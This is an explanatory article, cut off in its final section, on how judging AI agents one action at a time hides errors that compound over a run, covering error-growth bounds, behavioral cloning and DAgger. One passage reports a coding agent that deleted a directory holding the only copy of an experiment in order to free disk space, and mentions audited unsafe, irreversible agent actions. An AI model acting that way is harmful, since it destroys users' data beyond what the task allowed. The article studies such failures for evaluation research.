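# Why judging an agent's actions one at a time hides failures that build up over a run

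## What it means to judge an agent one action at a time

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or turning a steering wheel, and observes the result of each action before choosing the next. A common way to evaluate an agent is to judge its actions one at a time. The evaluator shows the agent a situation, checks whether the action it picks is right or safe, and reports the share of good answers, as one would score an image classifier on a set of photographs. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, and it shows which kinds of action go wrong. But an agent can score very well on it and still behave badly over a whole task. Researchers first worked out the mathematics of this problem in imitation learning, where machines learn by copying an expert, and the problem has since appeared in self-driving cars and in agents built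 on large language models.

### A task of a hundred steps

Suppose a small firm gives a language model agent a folder with a year's receipts and asks for an expense report. The agent opens each receipt, types the amount into a spreadsheet and files the receipt under the right month. Sometimes it also converts a currency or emails a colleague about a missing invoice. The whole job, including submitting the report at the end, takes 100 actions.

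The whole sequence, from opening the folder to submitting the report, is one *run*, also called a trajectory, a rollout or an episode. The number of steps in a run is its *horizon*, written T, so here T = 100. At each step the agent faces a *state*, which for a language model agent includes everything in its context so far: the request, the receipts it has read, and its own earlier entries, including any mistakes. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, here the language model and the software that connects it to the spreadsheet and the mailbox. The *expert* is the person or system whose actions count as correct, such as an experienced bookkeeper, a planning program or a stronger model. *Per-step accuracy* is the share of single actions that a judge finds correct or safe, averaged over a set of states.

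Where those states come from matters a lot. In *open-loop evaluation*, also called offline evaluation, the tester records the bookkeeper doing the job and then tests the agent on the recording. At step 40 the agent sees the first 39 steps as the bookkeeper took them and proposes an action. The tester compares the proposal with what the bookkeeper did and then discards it, so step 41 again starts from the bookkeeper's spreadsheet. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, test phone-operating agents this way. In their own dataset, a proposed tap counts as correct if it lands inside the box that annotators drew around the right button. They note that the method assumes that the model stays on the recorded path and that a history rebuilt from someone else's actions can stand in for the model's own.

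In *closed-loop evaluation*, also called online evaluation, the agent does the job itself, in a real or simulated system. If it types 1,450 instead of 14.50 at step 12, the wrong figure is still there at step 13 and is included in the total at step 99.

Safety testers often judge single actions too. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a framework for detecting risky agent behavior, defines step-level safety evaluation as labelling an action safe or unsafe before it takes effect. The judge sees the earlier steps of the run and the descriptions of the available tools, so judging actions one at a time need not mean judging them without context. Problems arise when someone averages the labels across many steps and runs.

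### The arithmetic of independent steps

That average fully describes an agent's reliability only under a strong assumption. The states must be drawn from a fixed set, like the photographs in a test set, and the agent's action in one state must not affect which state comes next. The agent must also pick the right action with the same probability p every time, whatever happened before. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed.

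If all this were true, the chance of getting two steps right would be p × p, and the chance of getting through T steps without an error would be p^T. Reliability engineers use the same product for a machine that stops when any one of its parts fails. At 99% per step, a 100-step run would be free of errors with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The agent would complete runs of length H half the time when p^H = 0.5, so H = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99.

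| Per-step accuracy | 100-step runs without an error | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and draw an optimistic lesson from it. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the half-success length ten times as long. The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model doesn't correct itself, so a single error fails the task. They treat both assumptions as simplifications. In their experiments, accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of what they call self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors.

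A similar curve appears in data on real tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) looked at research-engineering tasks that the evaluation group METR had measured by how long they take a human. Success fell with task length as if an agent ran a constant risk of failing in each minute of human working time, which would give every agent a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, whose extra parameter k equals 1 if the risk of failure stays constant and is below 1 if the risk declines during the task. He found that k was below 1 for every model and near 0.6 for most.

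If an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time, a constant risk of failure implies 25% success on two-hour tasks and 93% on six-minute ones. With a declining risk (k = 0.6), the figures are about 35% and 84%. The constant-risk formula therefore underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. It is less clear why the risk declines. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk were constant within each task, since agents tend to fail the hard ones early.

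### Two agents with the same score

Even a perfectly measured average leaves the result over whole runs open. Consider two agents that prepare expense reports of 100 steps each.

Agent A makes an error on 1% of steps, independently, as in the calculation above. About 63% of its reports contain at least one error, though most of those contain only one or two. Agent B makes no errors in 98% of its runs. In the other 2%, it misunderstands the date format at the start and gets half the steps wrong. Its error rate per step is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so it also scores 99%, but only 2% of its reports contain an error.

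Both agents also average one error per run, so the 99% figure doesn't show which is preferable. That depends on the harm the errors do. If each error leaks a password, B is far safer because it leaks passwords in one run in fifty, while A does so in two in three. If a reviewer can fix one wrong figure in a minute, but a report with fifty wrong figures goes to the tax office and brings a fine, A is better.

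Suppose an agent takes T steps per run and has an average error rate of ε per step. It then makes Tε errors per run on average. The share of runs with an error is largest when the errors are spread over as many runs as possible. That share is Tε, or 100% if Tε exceeds 1. The share is smallest, at ε, when the errors fill whole runs from the first step to the last. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to 100% of runs containing an error.

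*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a large study of real agent traffic by the AI company Anthropic, shows how wide that range is in practice. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from its public programming interface and had its model Claude classify each one separately. Claude judged that 0.8% appeared irreversible; a typical example is an email to a customer. If those calls came from sessions of 100 calls each, the share of sessions with at least one irreversible action could be anywhere from 0.8% to 80%. If irreversible calls occurred independently, the share would be 55%. The data cannot narrow this range because Anthropic, as it acknowledges, could not reconstruct how the individual calls combined into longer sequences. Irreversible actions are often harmless, but the same uncertainty would apply to harmful ones.

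We partly know where real agents fall between A and B. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents working on software, in computer terminals and on scientific data, with labels for every step in the first two groups. In software engineering, agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors therefore cluster, though less than agent B's do.

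The software runs averaged 28 steps. For a rough estimate, suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. About 4.7% of steps in a run of that length would then be wrong. If those errors were independent, 26% of runs would have no errors, but because errors clump together, 43% would. Some of the clumping probably occurs because an agent errs more often throughout a hard task, not because one error leads to the next. This distinction hardly affects the share of error-free runs, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to repair the agent.

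The averages so far have come from the agent's own runs, which is the favorable case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) expresses a policy's expected total cost over T steps as T times its average cost per step, averaged over the states that the policy itself reaches. If every error has a cost of 1, this total is the expected number of errors. Open-loop evaluation averages over the expert's states instead, so it does not guarantee even that number, and in the worst case the errors can grow with the square of T.

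### What the average leaves out

Set against the expense report, the assumption of independent draws from a fixed set omits four things:

1. Actions change later states, so an agent that has misfiled a receipt soon faces a folder that no recording of the bookkeeper contains.
2. Errors depend on earlier errors, since an agent that has read one date wrongly will probably read the next one wrongly too.
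3. Some errors can be undone and others cannot: the agent can retype an amount, but it cannot unsend an email.
4. Harm can lie in a combination of acceptable actions, as when an agent shares a folder with an outside accountant and later saves the staff's bank details in it.

These differences do not all affect the outcome in the same direction, so no single correction turns a per-step score into a run-level one. The chance to undo an error helps the agent. *UItron* (2025), which describes an agent for operating phones and computers, reports that the same model consistently did better online than offline. Any wrong step fails the whole task in the offline test, whereas an agent running online can notice the problem and try something else. Part of the difference may come from the grading, because a language model judged whether the online runs succeeded. States that drift away from the expert's,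 however, tend to hurt the agent's performance.

Harm from a combination of actions is a different problem, because the label on each action may be correct. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to step-level safety evaluation for this reason in *PASTABench*, and they treat safety as a property of the whole run. Judging isolated actions more accurately would not solve this problem, but a judge that sees the history might solve it if it recognizes what the earlier steps have made possible.

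### Finishing a task and being safe

Being correct is different from being safe, though the discussion so far has grouped them. An agent can do harm while finishing its task, or fail without hurting anyone. Much of the evidence about long runs is about whether agents finish their tasks, which is easier to check than safety because, for example, a program either passes its tests or doesn't.

Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent, told to build a software project, found the disk full and deleted the largest directory it could find. The build succeeded and the benchmark scored the run as solved, even though the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Their safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, none necessary for the task and three quarters irreversible.

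Whether an action is safe can also depend on facts that are not visible in the action. Resetting a database is routine on a developer's test machine but disastrous on the system that serves customers. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 716 coding tasks around this and similar hazards. They judged the completed runs, recording separately whether each run contained a violation and how it ended. The best of 13 models completed 31.0% of the tasks safely. Every task contains a hazard by design, so this figure does not estimate how often coding agents do harm in ordinary work.

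The distinction also affects which measure to use. If the aim is to finish a task, an error that the agent repairs wastes only a little time, and counting it as a failure makes the agent look worse than it is. But a single action can cause harm that good behavior in the rest of the run does not make up for. If the aim is to avoid harm, a better measure is therefore the *run-level violation rate*, the share of whole runs that contain at least one unsafe action or outcome. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting such a rate alongside the step-level counts, because agents on long tasks "can appear safe on averages while still exhibiting rare but catastrophic chains".

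## Behavioral cloning and how errors grow with the length of a run

Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to learn from an expert. An engineer records the expert doing the task, then uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded state. Training therefore rewards what an open-loop test measures, agreement with the expert in the states the expert visited, so it doesn't correct the failures that the test can't detect. Engineers who built robot vehicles this way saw these failures on the road about twenty years before anyone bounded the error mathematically.

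### Learning to steer from a good driver

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau trained the first version, described in *ALVINN*, on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads instead of a human's driving. The pictures showed roads from many positions and angles, and the network was trained to output the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven meters ahead. On new artificial pictures, it came within two units of the right answer, on a scale of 45, about 90% of the time. It also drove the real van along a 400-meter path through a wood at half a meter per second. That accuracy was evidently good enough for the path. One likely reason is that the training pictures included off-center views, so the network had learned to steer back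 after drifting.

Generating the pictures took six hours of computer time, and more complicated roads would have needed a far more elaborate generator. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the next version, which learned from a human driver. The driver steered the van for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network trained on each camera image paired with the steering direction at that moment.

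This is behavioral cloning, which has a flaw that Pomerleau had already pointed out in the earlier paper. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contains no examples of returning to it. When the network drives, small errors carry the van off center, into states the network was not trained on. The difference between the states in the data and the states the policy reaches when it acts is called *distribution shift*.

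In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau explains why it was impractical to have the driver swerve on purpose to supply the missing examples. Someone would have had to switch the learning off whenever the van veered away and on again when it returned, or the network would have learned to veer too. Swerving in traffic is also dangerous. Pomerleau instead wrote software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, showing the road as the camera would have seen it from a little to the side or at a slightly different angle. For each new image, a simple steering model calculated which direction would take the van back to the point the driver was heading for. This gave the network expert steering directions for states the driver had never visited.

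Pomerleau trained three networks on the same number of images each and compared how they drove on 100 meters of bicycle path. The network trained only on raw camera images soon drove off the right side of the path. A network trained with shifted images stayed on the path but wandered, driving on average 29 cm to the right of the center with a standard deviation of 63 cm. For the best network, Pomerleau also kept a varied stock of 200 images in training, so that the latest stretch of road did not dominate. Its average position was 3 cm from the center, with a standard deviation of 15 cm. Networks trained this way later drove up to 22 miles without intervention.

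However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing recovery examples. The training stretch ended in a long right turn, and Pomerleau attributes the crude network's failure to overlearning that turn. The shifted images could help with both problems because they made the training data more varied overall.

A network trained on invented states can learn to rely on features that real states lack. When Pomerleau's software shifted an image sideways, it had to fill in a strip that the camera had never seen, and an early version filled it with a sideways smear. The length of the smear closely tracked the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. The network then drove poorly on the road because real images had no smear.

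### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage distribution shift can do. Suppose that each step of a run has a cost between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost of a run of T steps. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the share of those states in which it picks a different action from the expert. Then

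J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The argument is short if the policy and the expert are both deterministic, meaning that each always takes the same action in a given state. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, it visits the same states and incurs the same costs as the expert would. The chance that it has disagreed by a given step is at most the sum of its error rates at all the steps so far, which is at most Tε. In the worst case, the policy incurs a cost of 1 at every step after the first disagreement, where the expert would have incurred 0. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε at each step, or T²ε over all T steps.

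*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a version that is easier to calculate with. If the error rate ε is the same at every step, the first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a policy that never recovers loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. For ε = 1% and T = 100, the expected loss is 37 steps, compared with one error per run for agent A in the expense report, whose errors were independent. For a run of 10 steps, the expected loss is about half a step, so making the run ten times as long increases the loss about seventyfold.

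The bound itself is even looser. For ε = 1% and T = 100, it allows an extra cost of 100, the same as failing at every step. It guarantees nothing unless ε is below 1/T, so on a task of a thousand steps, a policy must agree with the expert more than 99.9% of the time for the bound to be informative.

No one can improve the bound without further assumptions, because some tasks reach it. Ross and colleagues quote an example from the 2010 paper in which the policy's cost is (1 − εT) J(expert) + T²ε. The formula fits a task with a fork at the start. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the policy takes the wrong branch in 10% of runs. It copies the expert perfectly on the right branch, while the wrong branch costs 1 at every step. An open-loop test over all 100 steps would find an average accuracy of 99.9%, yet the expected extra cost is 10, which equals T²ε. A tester who broke the score down by step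 would see the problem, since accuracy would be 90% at the first step and 100% at every other step.

### A mistake that copies itself

Matti Kääriäinen had found the same quadratic growth in 2006, in a problem about predicting sequences. The learner trains on predicting the next output from the correct previous one, but at test time its input is its own previous output. Ross and colleagues give the expected number of mistakes over T steps as

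T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

Suppose a program must repeat a setting, either 0 or 1, on every line of a file. It copies the setting from the line above and miscopies it 1% of the time. Once the setting is wrong, it stays wrong until another miscopy flips it back. The chance that line t is wrong is therefore (1 − 0.98^t)/2, which is 1% on the first line, 9% on the tenth, 32% on the fiftieth and 43% on the hundredth. Over 100 lines, the program gets about 29 wrong on average. If it copied every line from the original instead, it would get one wrong on average.

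A more accurate program gets fewer lines wrong, but still many more than it would if its mistakes were independent. With a miscopying rate of 0.1%, it averages 4.7 wrong lines in 100, compared with 0.1 if the mistakes were independent.

Kääriäinen's example also separates two problems that occurred together in the van. The network trained only on raw images of a person's driving was less skilled off center, where it had never trained, and its mistakes affected the images it saw next. The copying program has only the second problem. It is just as accurate after a mistake as before one, but its mistakes accumulate because each output becomes the next input. A test that supplies the correct previous line every time would score it at 99%.

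### What one mistake costs

In both the fork and the copying task, nothing puts the learner right after an error. Many real tasks are kinder, and Ross and colleagues introduce a quantity u to express this. Let the policy take one wrong action at some point in a run and let the expert take over immediately afterwards. The extra cost over the rest of the run is the price of that one action, and u is an upper limit on this price across all the states the policy reaches. A task with a small u has high *recoverability*. They prove that

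J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε,

where ε is now the error rate on the policy's own states.

To see why, imagine a series of runs in which the policy acts first and the expert finishes. The expert handles the whole first run, and each later run gives the policy one more step, until the policy handles the last run alone. Giving the policy one more step changes the cost only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step, and then it adds at most u. The expected number of disagreements is Tε, so the total extra cost is at most uTε.

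If a good driver on a wide, empty road needs three steps to undo a wrong turn of the wheel, and each step has a cost of 1, then u = 3. A policy with an error rate of 1% on its own states then adds at most 3 to the cost of a 100-step run. On a track along a cliff edge, the same mistake can add cost at every remaining step, so u is close to T and the bound is again close to T²ε. Most jobs, like the expense report, contain some steps where a mistake is easy to undo and others where it is not.

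A small u does not by itself stop a cloned policy's errors from building up. In ALVINN's case u was small, because a human driver could easily have steered the van back to the middle of the path, but the network trained on raw images still drove off. The value of u depends on the task and the expert's skill. The learner's own ability to recover affects only ε, and only if the tester measures ε on states that the learner reaches. An open-loop test measures ε on the expert's states, so its result cannot go into the better formula. Ross and colleagues designed their training algorithm, DAgger, to lower the error rate on the learner's own states.

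### How many recordings a long task needs

These bounds take ε as given, but an engineer usually starts with a set of recordings and wants to know how good a policy they can yield. Ross and Bagnell's fork example does not answer that question. It shows that a policy with a small error rate can perform badly over a whole run, but not that such a policy is hard to avoid. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning copies the expert perfectly on this example after seeing a single run.

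Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any algorithm can do with N recorded runs of T steps each on a task with |S| possible states. They found that in the worst case, the algorithm's total shortfall relative to the expert is at least on the order of |S|T²/N. Plain cloning achieves this rate when the expert always takes the same action in the same state, so no other method can improve on its rate in the worst case, even one that can consult the expert during practice. Because the shortfall grows with the square of T, a task twice as long needs four times as many recordings to keep the total shortfall the same.

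Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, explain the intuition for why errors can grow with the square of a run's length. At each step, the learner has a chance of about |S|/N of being in a state for which the recordings do not show what the expert does at that step. It has to guess, and in the worst-case task a wrong guess puts it in a state it cannot recover from. By step t, the chance that this has happened is about |S|t/N, so adding up the losses over all T steps gives a total that grows with T². Consulting the expert does not help in this task because the expert could not escape that state either.

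The learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows more slowly with the length of the run if the learner knows how the environment responds to each action. It can then plan a way back from a mistake, as a driver who knows how the car handles can return to the road without having seen anyone do it. The shortfall then grows with T^(3/2), and the 2021 paper proves that no algorithm can do better in general once the task has at least three states. At this rate, a run twice as long needs about 2.8 times as many recordings to keep the shortfall the same.

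In the worst case, the expert may also follow an unrelated rule at every step, so its action in some state at step 10 does not help predict its action in the same state at step 11. Few practical systems work this way. A neural network normally uses the same parameters throughout a run, so a recording of 100 steps provides 100 examples of one rule, and a longer recording provides more.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how errors in behavioral cloning depend on the length of the run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarizes their result: the length of the run may do no harm if the engineer trains with the logarithmic loss. For each recorded action, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to that action. Language models train on the same loss. Because the logarithm of a product is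 the sum of the logarithms, the total loss for a recording is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would take the expert's whole sequence of actions in the recorded states. Training step by step therefore also optimizes a property of the whole run.

A simplified case shows how a bound on errors can be independent of the length of a run. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and the engineer picks any candidate that agrees with the expert at every step of 1,000 recorded runs. A candidate that departs from the expert at some point in a share q of runs has a (1 − q)^1000 chance of agreeing with all the recordings, which is tiny unless q is small. Even with a million candidates, the engineer can be 95% sure that the chosen policy leaves the expert's path in at most 1.7% of runs, however long the runs are.

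If a run is scored only on whether it passes or fails, the policy fails at most 1.7 percentage points more often than the expert, however long the run is. If every step after the policy departs from the expert can add 1 to the loss, the extra loss is at most 0.017 × T, which grows in proportion to the run's length, T.

The same calculation also gives the quadratic rate. If the expert can follow a separate rule at every step and chooses between two actions, there are 2^(|S|T) candidate policies, and the logarithm of that number grows with T. The share of runs with a departure then grows with |S|T/N, and the loss in performance grows with |S|T²/N, as in the 2020 worst-case result. The two results therefore agree once the number of candidate policies is taken into account.

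Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction. They trained imitators on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider, and scaled the reward so that longer runs did not count for more. In Walker2d, the gap between the imitator's reward and the expert's did not depend on the length of the run, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly as runs got longer.

Their guarantee, however, requires the expert's policy, or one that behaves identically, to be among the candidates. This assumption is usually called *expert realizability*, and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) objects that it often fails in practice. A self-driving car, for instance, perceives the road differently from the human it imitates. If the driver slows down because of something the car's sensors do not register, no policy based on those sensors can match the driver's actions in every state.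 More recordings then eventually stop reducing the error rate, and the worst-case guarantee for the part that remains is again T²ε.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Counting errors works when an action either matches the expert's or does not, as with a button press or a word. But a steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so a policy that outputs angles has an error rate of nearly 100%, and the quadratic bound is uninformative. For such actions, one has to measure how far each one is from the expert's, and it then matters a great deal whether the system shrinks or magnifies small differences.

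Suppose a car's steering errors add 1 mm to its distance from the expert's line at every step. If each step also shrinks the existing distance by 10%, the total never exceeds 1 cm, but if each step increases it by 10% instead, the first millimeter alone grows to almost 14 meters after 100 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can compound even in systems that damp disturbances. In the systems they consider, the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. For some tasks in these systems, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings alone makes errors during execution that are exponentially larger, as a function of T, than the error an algorithm can reach on the expert's states. This holds however the policy learned from the recordings.

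The proof starts with two systems, each with its own expert, and too few recordings for the learner to tell which system it faces. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert. A learner that follows the recordings closely therefore risks applying one expert's corrections to the other's system, where they increase the deviation instead of reducing it.

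They also simulated a system built on this principle. A network trained by ordinary cloning drifted far off. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and better still when it predicted four or eight actions at a time and carried them out without observing the state in between. Random control inputs and no input at all gave larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate because the system was stable, and in the long run both did better than every learned policy.

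Plain cloning avoids exponential growth and keeps errors under control if the expert steers the system stably and the recordings, like Pomerleau's shifted images, are sufficiently spread out over the states around the expert's usual path. Policies that are not smooth, or that commit to several actions at once, can also avoid the specific problem used in the proof. If the system itself may be unstable, changing the kind of policy no longer helps, and without such spread-out recordings, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns from recordings alone.

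### From a worst case to a particular agent

The results differ mainly in what they assume about the expert, the environment and the actions:

| Assumptions | Growth of the extra cost with run length T | Recordings needed for a run twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each step, unknown environment | T² | 4 times as many |
| Separate rule for each step, known environment | T^(3/2) | 2.8 times as many |
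| One rule for all steps, expert among the candidates, a cost at every step | T | Twice as many |
| One rule for all steps, expert among the candidates, whole run passes or fails | None | The same number |
| Continuous actions, smooth deterministic policy | Exponential | No fixed multiple |

The first two rows and the last describe worst cases, while the other two give upper limits for every task that meets the assumptions. A language model agent picks its words from a finite list and uses the same parameters at every step, so it is closer to the middle of the table than to either end. Simchowitz and colleagues also treat text as a discrete problem, in which errors compound at most polynomially. It is less clear whether the expert is among the candidates, because a model that copies the recorded work of people or of stronger models may lack knowledge that they used.

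A worst-case bound is also a poor predictor of how a typical system will behave. The proof of the exponential result shows that errors can grow that fast in a carefully constructed system with continuous actions. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but its imitator did no worse on longer runs.

Rahman and colleagues studied software agents whose errors cluster. If the chance of an error at each step depends only on the previous step, the error rates in that study imply an average of about 4.8 wrong steps in a run of 100 and about 9.6 in a run of 200, so the number grows in proportion to length. If the same agents had stayed lost after their first error, as the quadratic argument assumes, the average for 100 steps would be 69. The agents evidently recover much of the time, but this estimate ignores how serious each error is, so deleting the only copy of an experiment counts the same as mistyping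 a file name.

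## DAgger: training on the situations the learner gets itself into

The better bound on an imitator's extra cost, uTε, requires a low error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches. An engineer cannot record those states in advance, because they depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the training data. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) deals with this circular dependence by alternating between running the policy and retraining it. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and researchers now use versions of it to train language model agents.

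### Run, label, retrain

In its simplest form, the algorithm works like this:

1. The expert does the task a few times, and the engineer records each state together with the expert's action.
2. The engineer trains a policy on the recordings. Up to this point, the method is ordinary behavioral cloning.
3. The policy does the task itself, and the engineer records the states it reaches.
4. The expert goes through these states and gives the action it would have taken in each. The labels do not change the run, which has followed the policy's own actions.
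5. The engineer adds the new examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Suppose the expense-report agent types 1,450 instead of 14.50 at step 12. The bookkeeper's own recordings contain no such mistake. Under DAgger, the bookkeeper reads the agent's log and notes that the right action at step 13 is to go back and correct the amount. If the agent carried on without fixing it, the amount is still wrong at step 14, and the bookkeeper gives the same answer. The next version of the agent therefore trains on examples of repairing a mistake, which Pomerleau had to create artificially by shifting camera images.

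The old examples stay in the collection because once a policy has learned to keep away from a ditch, its latest runs contain no examples of getting out of one. If the engineer trained only on those runs, the next policy could forget how to get out.

Two earlier methods by Ross and Bagnell also trained on states the learner itself reached. One trained a separate policy for every step of the run, which is impractical when runs are long. The other, SMILe, produced a random mixture of all the policies it had trained, including the bad early ones. DAgger instead produces a single policy, which can be deterministic.

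### Sharing control with the expert

The first few policies are trained on little data and may spend whole runs in states that a better policy would never visit. DAgger therefore has an optional mixing parameter, β. In round i, the expert chooses each action with probability β_i, and the current policy chooses it otherwise. Setting β to 1 in the first round produces ordinary expert recordings. After that, β can drop to 0 at once or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds tends to 0.

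Even a small β has a large effect on long runs. With β at 1%, the policy acts alone throughout only 37% of 100-step runs. In the others, the expert acts at least once and may undo a mistake that would otherwise have affected later steps.

### What the guarantee says

Under certain assumptions, at least one of the policies that DAgger produces satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1).

As before, u is an upper bound on the cost of one wrong action, and O(1) is an extra cost that does not grow with T. The number of rounds, N, must be roughly proportional to uT, ignoring logarithmic factors.

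The new quantity, ε_N, is the lowest average loss that any single policy the learner can represent would achieve when imitating the expert on the states pooled from all N rounds. If the loss counts disagreements with the expert, ε_N is an error rate. It stays high, however many rounds the engineer runs, if the policy is too simple or the expert relies on information that the learner lacks.

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round, the algorithm chooses a policy, and its loss is that policy's error rate on the states the policy reaches. An algorithm is called *no-regret* if its average loss over many rounds comes arbitrarily close to that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, which here is ε_N. Retraining on all the data collected so far is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex, a kind of bowl shape. The average error rate of the policies on their own states is then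 close to ε_N, and at least one policy does no worse than that average. Substituting its error rate for ε in the bound uTε gives the result.

Large neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition, so for them the theorem is more a motivation than a guarantee. The theorem is also pessimistic about how much training is needed. With only a few runs per round, the basic analysis requires on the order of T² rounds, or about a million for a task of 1,000 steps. In the first experiment, which had laps of that length, 15 rounds were enough.

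### Karts, obstacles and handwriting

That experiment used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct joystick positions, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from a shrunken game image, updating its steering five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The cloned driver did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover. DAgger's driver almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. SMILe's driver still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The methods were compared at equal amounts of data, so the difference comes from which states the examples covered.

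In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of its actions. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned player sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where the expert had never been, and got stuck. DAgger's player also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert labeled those states with the actions it would take, and later versions learned to jump free.

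Stages were about 4,250 units long on average. DAgger's player covered 2,980 units when the expert acted only in the first round and 3,030 when β was halved every round. Ross and colleagues suggest that a player acting alone gets stuck and fills the data with near-identical examples, while an occasional expert action frees it to see more of the stage. Too much help slowed learning. When β shrank by only 10% a round, the expert was still taking 13.5% of the actions in round 20, and the player was still improving when training stopped. Even the best player covered only about 70% of a stage. Part of the shortfall probably reflects a high ε_N, since the planner used information missing from the player's inputs.

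The third task was to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous predicted letter as a clue to the next. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. One trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the classifier's own predictions, got 85.5%. Earlier mistakes have limited influence on this task because each letter comes with 128 new pixels, and only the 26 inputs that encode the previous letter depend on what the classifier predicted before. Ross and colleagues use this to explain why a rival method was stable on the task, and it probably also explains why DAgger's gain was modest.

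### Handing a run over to the expert

A language model agent's state includes its own output, so its states can drift from the expert's even when the files it works on are the same. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift in agents that fix software bugs. On ten tasks, they ran three models 50 times each: the expert (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and two smaller models trained on its runs to imitate it. They then converted the history at each turn into a vector and compared the smaller models' vectors with the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept growing slowly after that.

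Lauffer and colleagues' remedy changes DAgger by having the expert finish runs that the student, the model in training, starts. The expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30, without being told that another model wrote the earlier steps. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, after which the expert found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part.

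If the expert takes over and finishes the run, we can check whether its corrections worked. Standard DAgger collects single expert actions that nobody carries out, so there is no outcome to check. However, the expert's actions, rather than the student's, lead to the states after the handover, so DAgger's guarantee does not apply.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, where hidden tests decide whether the agent's code solves the problem. A student with 32 billion parameters (32B) solved 31.2% before this training and 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete expert runs. When it trained instead on 2,000 complete expert runs and 961 handover runs, it solved 40.0%, which is 20 more tasks than with expert runs alone, from slightly less data. A mixture also worked better than handover runs alone.

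The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, show how easily this training goes wrong:

- When the 32B student also trained on its own part of each run, it solved only 31.8%, so nearly all the benefit disappeared. For a 7B student, the change made no difference.
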